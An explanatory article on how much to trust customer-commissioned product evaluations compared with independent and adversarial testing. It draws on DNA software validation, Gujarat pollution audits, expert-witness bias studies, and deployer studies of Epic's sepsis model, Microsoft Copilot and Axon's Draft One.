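# Customer-commissioned evaluations and their credibility compared with adversarial testing

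## Who commissions evaluations, and what they control

In a customer-commissioned evaluation, the organisation that uses a product tests it or pays someone else to test it. Police forces commission evaluations of face recognition, hospitals commission them for diagnostic software, and employers commission them for hiring tools. They may then cite the results to courts, patients or staff as grounds for trusting the product. How much trust the results deserve depends a good deal on who chose the test, and also on how the product performs in adversarial testing, where testers try to make it fail.

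Crime laboratories offer a well-documented case. A swab from the grip of a gun may carry DNA from several people, and laboratories can buy probabilistic genotyping software to interpret such mixtures. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, over 100 US police and state laboratories use it. The analyst enters the mixed profile, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program returns a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, a leading program, announced in March 2025 that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026).

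The American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020) requires two validations before a laboratory uses the software on real cases. The supplier may carry out the "developmental" validation, which shows that the formulae and settings perform as expected. The laboratory must carry out the "internal" validation itself, on samples of known composition that it generates, and cannot replace it with the supplier's study. The FBI's quality standards impose the same duty, according to the *QAS 2025 Guidance Document* (2025) from SWGDAM, a group of US and Canadian DNA scientists. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader then reviews and approves the documentation.

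Auditors review the laboratory's validation file, but *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the audit as a series of questions answered yes, no or not applicable, such as whether the laboratory did mixture studies and sensitivity studies. The auditor has no mechanism for judging how reliably the software performed. Once a validation has passed one external audit, later auditors need not review it again, as SWGDAM explains. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, which Jin and colleagues cite, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its output. A study that the customer designed, ran and approved can therefore be part of the reason a jury hears the software's result.

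### Parties and arrangements

The supplier makes and sells the product. The deployer, here the laboratory, uses it on other people. The evaluator carries out the test. For an internal validation, the evaluator is usually the laboratory's staff, though Butler and colleagues note that a laboratory may outsource the analysis to a commercial provider. Judges, juries and prosecutors rely on the result. It affects the defendant most of all, but the standard gives the defendant no part in either validation. These roles shift with the setting, so an analyst who uses the supplier's information while the laboratory is choosing a program becomes a provider of information when testifying. The usual conclusion of a validation is that the product is "fit for purpose", and Butler and colleagues ask whose purpose matters, since a laboratory, an officer of the court and a software company may see it differently.

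Evaluations fall into five arrangements, according to who orders the work and who does it. In self-testing, the supplier examines its own product, as when a developer runs the developmental validation. In a supplier-paid evaluation, the supplier chooses and hires an outsider, such as a contract laboratory. In a customer-commissioned evaluation, the deployer orders or runs the work, as in internal validation.

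In a publicly funded independent evaluation, a body that gains nothing from a particular result pays for the work and chooses the evaluator. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator, the official who oversees forensic standards, commissioned a joint study of DNA mixtures in which the country's forensic laboratories took part, according to the Regulator's guidance *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*. The laboratories agreed closely on what the DNA profiles were but differed a great deal in how they evaluated and reported them, and there were sometimes differences within a single laboratory. No laboratory could have discovered the differences between laboratories by validating its own software in-house.

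In the fifth arrangement, which is adversarial, the evaluator's task is to find failures. The closest equivalent in DNA casework is the defence expert. Coble, Buckleton and colleagues (2016) recommend in *DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics* that suppliers let scientists working for the defence attend training and obtain the software.

Real studies mix these arrangements. SWGDAM's draft guide, *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, advises laboratories to select data that challenge the system and expose its limits, which adds an adversarial element to a customer's own study. The supplier can also be involved in such a study. Coble and colleagues recommend that the supplier write instructions for validating its software and that users base their validation plans on them. Cybergenetics (2023), which sells the rival program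 TrueAllele, states that it provides all validation studies, including its customers' internal ones, in every case that needs disclosure material. Knowing that a customer commissioned a study is therefore not enough to determine how much the supplier shaped it.

### Before and after the purchase

A deployer that has not yet bought a product wants to know whether it works. The deployer has little to lose from a harsh test, which may keep it from signing a bad contract. At this stage its interests are close to those of the people who will rely on the result, and a customer's study looks like better evidence than a supplier's because the customer earns nothing if the product passes.

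After the purchase, the deployer still wants a working product, but it also has an interest in defending the one it bought. The laboratory has spent the money, trained its analysts and reported cases, so a bad result could cast doubt on past convictions and on colleagues who testified. When the supplier changes the program in a way that may affect results, the standard lets the laboratory decide whether to do a new validation, a smaller performance check or neither, as long as it documents its justification. By then, the laboratory may have used the earlier version in casework for years. Even the first internal validation may come after the laboratory has largely committed to the program, since it has to test the program in-house with its own data.

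This argument rests on incentives, and laboratories have conflicting ones. According to Jin and colleagues, courts in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* excluded the software's output because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' validations had established. Such rulings give laboratories reason to test widely, but also to declare a wide range. Butler and colleagues mention that some laboratories restrict themselves, with policies of not interpreting mixtures of more than three people or not reporting likelihood ratios below a million. The DNA case makes the influence of past decisions easy to see, but not the strength of that influence.

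### Five decisions

Whoever orders an evaluation may control who conducts it, the test conditions, the metrics, the scope, and what gets published. The DNA laboratory has much of the control over all five.

The laboratory that commissions the evaluation supplies the evaluator and employs the technical leader who signs off on it. It also sets most of the test conditions. The standard requires it to include degraded DNA and small amounts of DNA as well as pristine samples, but sets no minimum number of samples. This matters because a mixture with plenty of DNA from two people is far easier to interpret than one with traces from four.

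The metrics are less obvious because a likelihood ratio, unlike a thermometer reading, has no true value to check it against. A laboratory can instead run samples whose contributors it knows and count the results that point the wrong way. Coble and colleagues recommend noting how often the program gives a ratio above 1 for someone who was not in the mixture, and below 1 for someone who was. Someone still has to decide whether a ratio of 3 for a non-contributor is an error or ordinary variation.

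The samples must represent the casework for which the laboratory intends to use the software, and the laboratory decides what that casework is. Jin and colleagues found that a study can comply with the standard without setting any limits on use. The standard is being revised, and OSAC (2025), the US body that keeps a registry of forensic standards, listed the proposal in its December 2025 bulletin.

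The laboratory's control is greatest over publication. It must keep its records for third parties to examine but usually does not make them public, and Butler and colleagues could draw on only 20 publicly accessible summaries of internal validations. Several laboratories invited the NIST team to look at their studies in private. The team declined, reasoning that this would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST.

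If an outsider makes one of these decisions, the commissioner still controls the other four. Even a fully independent evaluator will report a pass if given only easy samples, and that result will be nearly worthless even though it is accurate.

### Kinds of study and one measure of error

- In a validation study, someone tests a method to show that it works under stated conditions. Example: a laboratory runs new software on three-person mixtures that it prepared from volunteers' DNA.
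- In a proficiency test, laboratories receive samples with known or agreed answers as a check on their work. Example: a test provider posts the same mixture to fifty laboratories and compares their reports. Butler and colleagues found that current DNA tests mostly use one person's DNA or simple two-person mixtures, so a pass says little about harder casework.
- A black-box study measures how often examiners are right on samples of known origin, without looking into how they decide. Example: firearms examiners compare pairs of cartridge cases, and only the researchers know which pairs came from the same gun.
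- In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product. Example: a hospital draws lots to choose which wards receive a sepsis alarm, then compares deaths.
- The false positive rate is the share of true non-matches, or harmless cases, that a method wrongly reports as matches or hits. Example: of 1,000 comparisons with people who were not in the mixture, 4 come back as support for their presence, a rate of 0.4%.

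In AI, "black-box access" describes a restriction on the evaluator, who can send a model inputs and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internal parameters, training data or code. A forensic black-box study, by contrast, is a design that a researcher might choose even with full access, because the study only needs to measure how often the answers are right.

### What a passed test is worth

The arithmetic that the DNA software applies to a suspect also works for a product. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025) define the likelihood ratio as the amount of support for one proposition relative to another. Let the two propositions be that the product works and that it does not. A passed test then supports the product by the ratio

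P(pass if it works) / P(pass if it does not)

and the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a hospital thinks an alarm system has a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. On an easy test, a working system passes 95% of the time and a useless one 76%. Passing multiplies the odds by 1.25, the ratio of those rates, which raises the probability to about 24%. On a hard test, a working system passes 80% of the time and a useless one 8%. Passing multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the probability to about 71%. Failing either test would lower it to about 5%. The hard test is better evidence, even though a working system fails it more often, because a useless system rarely passes.

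Control over the five decisions matters because it can raise the chance that a bad product passes. Suppose the commissioner can run the hard test five times, with independent results, and publish only a pass. A useless system then has a 34% chance of passing at least once, and a working one is almost certain to. The working system is now only about 3 times as likely as the useless one to produce a pass, down from 10 times with a single test. Even if no one lies, a reader who knows of only one test will overrate the product.

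Using this ratio requires a definition of "works" that specifies for which patients, on which samples and how often. It also requires the probability that a bad product would pass, which is hard to estimate because the direct method is to run products already known to be bad through the same test, and few commissioners have reason to do that. In practice, the ratio is mostly useful as a reminder to consider how likely a product would have been to pass a study if it didn't work.

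The largest bodies of measured evidence on how payment affects results concern manufacturers that fund trials of their own products and firms that pay their own auditors, not deployers. Both gain directly from a favourable report, through sales or by escaping a penalty. A deployer such as a police force or hospital gains in neither way, so applying the findings to deployers is an inference. The inference looks safer for a deployer that has already bought a product and has past decisions to defend than for one still choosing. The findings could also understate the problem among deployers, because a manufacturer's drug trial must satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval, while a deployer's in-house study may have to satisfy only the deployer.

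## What changes when the client picks and pays the evaluator

Studies funded by an interested party could have more favorable results than independent ones even if the money had no effect on the evaluator, because a company may be more willing to pay for a test that it expects its product to pass. Comparisons of drug trials by sponsor have the same problem. To isolate the effect of the relationship, researchers have to vary who picks or pays the evaluator while keeping the thing evaluated the same. Economists have done this with pollution audits in India, and psychologists with expert witnesses in the United States. The clients in these studies were factories under inspection and lawyers in a court case, not deployers.

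### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which takes air and water samples on three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator can close a factory that breaks the limits and can strike off an auditor who files false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with a reformed one at all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A random draw left 240 factories in the ordinary system and moved 233 into the reformed one for 2009 and 2010.

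The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the readings were. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

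Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors had no warning. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
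| Airborne particles: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, the gap between 85% and 56% means that about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of these false readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. The back-checks did not cluster in that range, which rules out two innocent explanations. Plants might have saved money by cleaning up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet, but either would have made the back-checks cluster there too.

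Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full set of samples and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 at textile plants, the most common kind. So some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The reform cut false compliance by 81%, to about 5% of readings, but a remaining surplus of particle readings just below the limit shows that some continued. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a pass was worth as evidence. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they must also have passed about 65% of the readings over it in the ordinary system and about 14% under the reform. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5 in the ordinary system and about 7 under the reform.

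Audit firms volunteered for the reformed system, but differences in honesty between firms cannot explain why readings showed compliance less often under it. Some firms worked under both systems at once: 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms. The extra income and the knowledge of being in a study cannot explain the result either, because both should have changed a firm's work at all its plants. The evidence is weaker on a stricter measure, the gap between each report and the back-check at the same plant. On that measure, the same-firm estimate points in the same direction, but chance could account for it (p = 0.12).

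About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since only plants far over the limit had much to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below 1.5 times the limit.

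More frequent government inspections seem to have achieved less. In a report for the study's funder, also called *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a parallel trial that roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year per plant. In their preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

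Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part caused the effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Given only a higher fee, auditors could keep the money and carry on as before. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient, and random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary ones. But all the reformed plants' auditors became eligible at the same time, so anything else that changed for them then could also explain the rise. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300 from lower pollution.

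This remedy would work better against some faults in product evaluations than others. Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, which a back-check catches by repeating the measurements. But if an evaluator of DNA software pleased a client by using easy samples, repeating the measurements on those samples would only confirm the pass.

### Experts and the side that hired them

Payment might also affect evaluators who are trying to be accurate. US courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists about how dangerous an offender is, and one side has usually hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 such experts to score the same offenders' files and misled them about who the client was.

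According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first received free training on two instruments for assessing offenders. Three weeks later they met a retired lawyer, who spoke to them for about 15 minutes as a member of either the prosecution or the defence. They then scored three or four files for $100 per file. The team had randomly assigned the experts to a side (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*). Only four participants saw through the deception.

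One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is scored out of 40 and requires a good deal of judgement, for example about whether an offender is "glib". On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave average scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. Across both instruments, the largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations.

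The team also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Ordinary disagreement between scorers should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs. Six points can matter a great deal because a score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as especially dangerous.

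The other instrument, the Static-99R, estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend and leaves less to the scorer's judgement. Its scores leaned the same way, but less strongly. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (RSOL Wisconsin, 2013), a post by a group that campaigns on sex-offender laws.

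Stricter scoring rules therefore seem to help, though an expert still has to explain what a score means. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites work by Chevalier and colleagues showing that real evaluators reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. A hospital's evaluator could likewise count a diagnostic program's errors exactly and still have considerable discretion in judging whether that many errors is acceptable.

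No expert in the experiment believed that a neutral party, such as the court, had hired them. The experiment therefore measures the difference between the two sides' scores but can't show how far each side had moved from a neutral score. The defence's experts may have shifted as much as the prosecution's. Adversarial testing carries a similar risk, because someone hired to find failures may be too quick to count a borderline result as a failure.

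### Later tests of allegiance

Studies of real Canadian cases, which Otzipka and Volbert review, found similar patterns in PCL-R scores from experts working for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Results have been less consistent in later experiments on a different task, judging whether a witness's statement is credible. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance by giving participants a letter from one side that stressed its position, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not produce it with much the same method.

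Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of the same child sexual abuse case. They randomly told each participant that the client was the defence, the court, or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim alongside the state. Ratings of the credibility of the alleged victim's statement did not differ significantly by client. However, participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Using a grid to compare rival explanations did not significantly change either result.

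This is a weaker test than the American one. More than half of the participants were students, they received vouchers worth €5 or €7, and the researchers recruited fewer people than planned. The participants also never met a lawyer who treated them as part of a team. Still, the null result on ratings is a reason not to treat 0.85 standard deviations as the usual effect size, especially since that was the largest difference in the original experiment.

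Readers who check only an evaluator's overall rating could miss a slant in the evidence chosen to support it.

Allegiance also seems to depend on how clear the evidence is. Otzipka and Volbert describe an experiment by McAuliff and Arter in which allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. If product evaluations work the same way, the client's identity should matter most for mediocre products, which are also the ones buyers most need evaluated, and least for products that plainly work or fail.

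### Shopping, repeat business and loyalty

A client can get a favourable result by choosing an evaluator who is already lenient. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion study of the audit market, describes how plants in Gujarat shopped for auditors who would report them as compliant. The auditors varied enough to make shopping worthwhile. The best were unbiased on average, while the worst reported pollution 1.5 standard deviations below the back-checks. Lawyers also seek out experts they have reason to believe will support their side, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

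Evaluators also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in US jurisdictions with the death penalty. Eighteen (9%) would work on capital cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. They opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any client. No one would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence, and 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence and the court. Self-selection was therefore limited to a minority. The American experiment assigned experts to clients at random, which rules out both kinds of selection, so the gap between its experts must have arisen after they had a client.

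The hope of further work can also make an evaluator lenient, even if the client chose it blindly the first time. An auditor in Gujarat who became known for leniency could expect more work from the same plant or others like it. Duflo and colleagues point to similar evidence from finance. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An investor who pays for a rating is in much the same position as a deployer that commissions a test before buying, so this study is closer than the pollution audits to the contrast between supplier-paid and customer-commissioned evaluation. The study does not establish which agency was more accurate.

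Loyalty to a client may also influence evaluators without their noticing. Neal and Grisso (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Bias in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish deliberate spin from bias that the expert is unaware of, and think the second is probably the bigger problem because colleagues tend to recognise a "hired gun". The participants in the American experiment seemed unaware of their bias. Pacific Standard reports that even after the researchers sent them their scores, they tended to think others were the vulnerable ones, with public employees suspecting private practitioners and older experts suspecting younger ones.

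Even here, loyalty and money are hard to separate. The lawyer had hinted at future work, according to RSOL Wisconsin, so some of the experts may have been trying to earn another invitation. If money is the main cause, a flat fee and a ban on rehiring should remove most of the bias. If loyalty is, they may not, and hiding the client's identity from evaluators would help more.

A laboratory that validates its own DNA software could face all of these pressures, but neither experiment shows how large their combined effect would be.

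### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo and colleagues found that reputation had not kept most of the client-paid audit market they studied honest. The usual defence of client-paid evaluation is that a firm that passes everyone will lose clients because its reports will stop convincing anybody. Of the 17 audit firms that plants in the ordinary system had hired, 15 reported less pollution on average than the back-checkers found, and for seven of those 15 the gap was too large to put down to chance. The other two were about right.

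A few accurate auditors had stayed in business, though, which is surprising if every plant wants a low reading. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with a 12% higher fee, although the estimate is imprecise because there were so few firms. It was also associated with about 22% fewer costly penalties for the client. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to prove themselves to the regulator, while dirtier plants used lenient ones. If so, reputation affected which auditors plants chose but didn't stop lenient auditors from operating.

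Each firm that worked under both systems reported fewer violations when the plant had chosen and paid it, even though its reputation was at stake under both. This is further evidence against relying on reputation.

Expert witnesses also have reputations to protect, and they face cross-examination. But according to Pacific Standard, the scoring gap in the American experiment did not vary with experience. If years of such scrutiny had taught experts to correct themselves, the gap might have been smaller among the more experienced. Concern for reputation gives experts a reason to avoid bias they notice, but it helps little if they believe only their colleagues are biased.

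Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in markets where a few large evaluators dominate, because each has more to lose, but they add that recent US experience suggests this is not enough without oversight. Reputation also depends on readers being able to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Gujarat's regulator received every audit report, ran its own inspections, and had a fair idea which auditors to believe. A jury that hears about one laboratory's validation of its DNA software has no comparable record.

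## When buyers study AI products they have adopted

Two prominent studies by deployers contradict the suppliers' claims, which suggests that deployers don't always go easy on products they already use. Researchers at a US hospital found that its sepsis alarm performed much worse than the supplier had reported, and a police department found no time savings from a report-writing tool whose supplier advertised savings of 82%. A trial of an office assistant across the UK government was much more favourable to the product, although one participating department ran extra tests and reached a more guarded conclusion.

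### A hospital tests its sepsis alarm

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

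Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

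In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of the model on the hospital's own patients in a leading medical journal. The test covered more than 38,000 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model's AUC was 0.63. According to figures in Patient Safety Solutions' summary, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest. Since about 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, these rates imply that the model raised alerts in about 18% of all hospitalisations, and that roughly seven in eight of those were false alarms.

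Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But he objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

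The Michigan team also discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can gain accuracy from the order without giving the doctor any new information. Epic and Michigan answered somewhat different questions, and Michigan's was closer to what a hospital needs to know.

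*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The top of that range matches the top of Epic's own range, so a customer's study can agree with the supplier's figures without being biased.

Michigan was able to keep using the product after publishing a bad result about it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital used the first version for live alerts until November 2024, when it switched to a revised one. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. A deployer that can criticise a product and keep using it has less reason to defend the purchase. A crime laboratory has more to lose,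 because its old cases might come back to court.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis, which addresses the Michigan team's objection to billing codes. Each hospital can also tune the model on data from its own past patients.

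Wong and colleagues tested the new version at Michigan and three other US health systems that had adopted it, using 227,091 patient encounters. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic's staff had given the researchers in a video meeting. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. False alarms remained a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed in the next 12 hours.

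Wong also led the critical 2021 study, which makes the better result more convincing than it would be from a team that had never failed a product.

But the hospitals' reliance on the product limited what they could test. Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions silently and compared them, but the hospitals needed live alerts to care for patients, so the new model had to be judged while doctors were acting on its alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert itself could have helped a patient meet the definition and made the prediction look correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

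Epic also had some influence on which patients the analysis included. On its advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because early scores were unreliable. This excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at Michigan. The paper reports the exclusion, but a hospital that looks only at the AUC would not know that the model offers these patients no reliable warning.

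### Copilot in the British civil service

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Twelve UK government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff between September and December 2024, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Government Digital Service, the government's central technology team, ran the trial and published this report itself.

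The headline finding, based on users' own estimates, was that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a full working year. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* also notes that 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Microsoft hosts a copy of the report on its UK website, so the customer's study now also serves as publicity for the supplier.

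The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). Its own analysts carried out a separate evaluation (Department for Business and Trade, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week, 300 licence holders, about a third of the total, kept a diary of the tasks they did with Copilot and estimated how long each would have taken without it.

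The analysts then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

Even after these adjustments, the diaries roughly agree with the cross-government figure. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of tasks gives about two hours per diary for the week, or 24 minutes per working day. The calculation is rough because the published averages are rounded, but it suggests that the department's analysts would have reached much the same headline figure if they had relied on the diaries alone.

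Six Copilot users and five colleagues without it then did short exercises while an evaluator observed and timed them. A second analyst scored the results blind, from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
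| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the diaries had shown savings on that task. They finished their slides much faster but made far more errors, so measuring only time would have made the slides look like a success. They completed summaries more accurately and in about a third of the time.

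With only eleven people, one skilled Excel user could change a whole row of results, and the department treats these results as supplementary. The scoring may also not have been fully blind, because some Copilot users added the department's standard AI disclaimer to their work. Unless someone removed it first, the disclaimer would have shown scorers who had used Copilot.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, though it had collected little data on that question. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had them.

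A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, also relied on what staff reported. It had no measurements from before the trial and did not allocate licences at random. The analysts adjusted for how keen each person was on AI, which should remove some of the bias, but the figures for time saved are still staff estimates.

### A police department times its reports

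Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft the written part of the incident report, which the officer edits and approves. At the launch, Axon said trials had saved about an hour of paperwork a day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024).

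Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the 82% figure was an estimate by officers, given in a customer testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado.

The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, was trying out Draft One before adopting it fully when it asked Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, to evaluate it. Adams recalls the request in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting randomised trial. Matthew Barter is a lieutenant in the department, but the other researchers worked at universities. The team had no funding for the study, declared no conflicts of interest and registered its analysis plan in advance.

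The researchers randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

The main analysis is only weak evidence against Axon's claim of an 82% time saving. Reports in the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less on average than those in the other group, which averaged 111 minutes, but a few extremely long reports made both averages very uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. An 82% saving would be 91 minutes, which is within that interval.

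The extra analyses, which were not in the registered plan, are much more informative. With the longest 5% of reports excluded, Draft One users took about 3 minutes longer than the 47-minute average for non-users, with an interval from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. An analysis of all 755 reports on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, gives a range from roughly 20% less time to 20% more. These results are compatible with a modest time saving but make a saving of 82% implausible.

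The measured time also included entering details of every witness, suspect and piece of evidence, which Draft One doesn't do. It could therefore have saved some time on the narrative without much reducing the total. But the total matters more to a department that wants its officers back on patrol. Barter told Proof News that officers probably also lost time checking and correcting the drafts.

Axon responded that its figures reflected the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, which works out to 22 minutes per report. Any such total depends on how long the reports would have taken without the tool, which Manchester's comparison group was meant to estimate.

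### What the officers thought

Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. Adams treats this belief as mistaken, but some officers could have saved time while others lost it, even if the average effect was near zero.

Officers gave similar ratings of how much the tool speeds up the work whether or not they had used it, so their opinions seem to have depended more on their expectations than on using it. Barter suggests another explanation, that drafting with AI feels faster because it takes less thought. In either case, a department that had only asked its officers would have received a fairly good review of a product that saved little or no time.

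The same problem affects tests by developers. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of another report-writing system, says that the system saved officers 42% of their usual writing time, but this figure was also reported by the officers themselves.

### Later tests of report-writing tools

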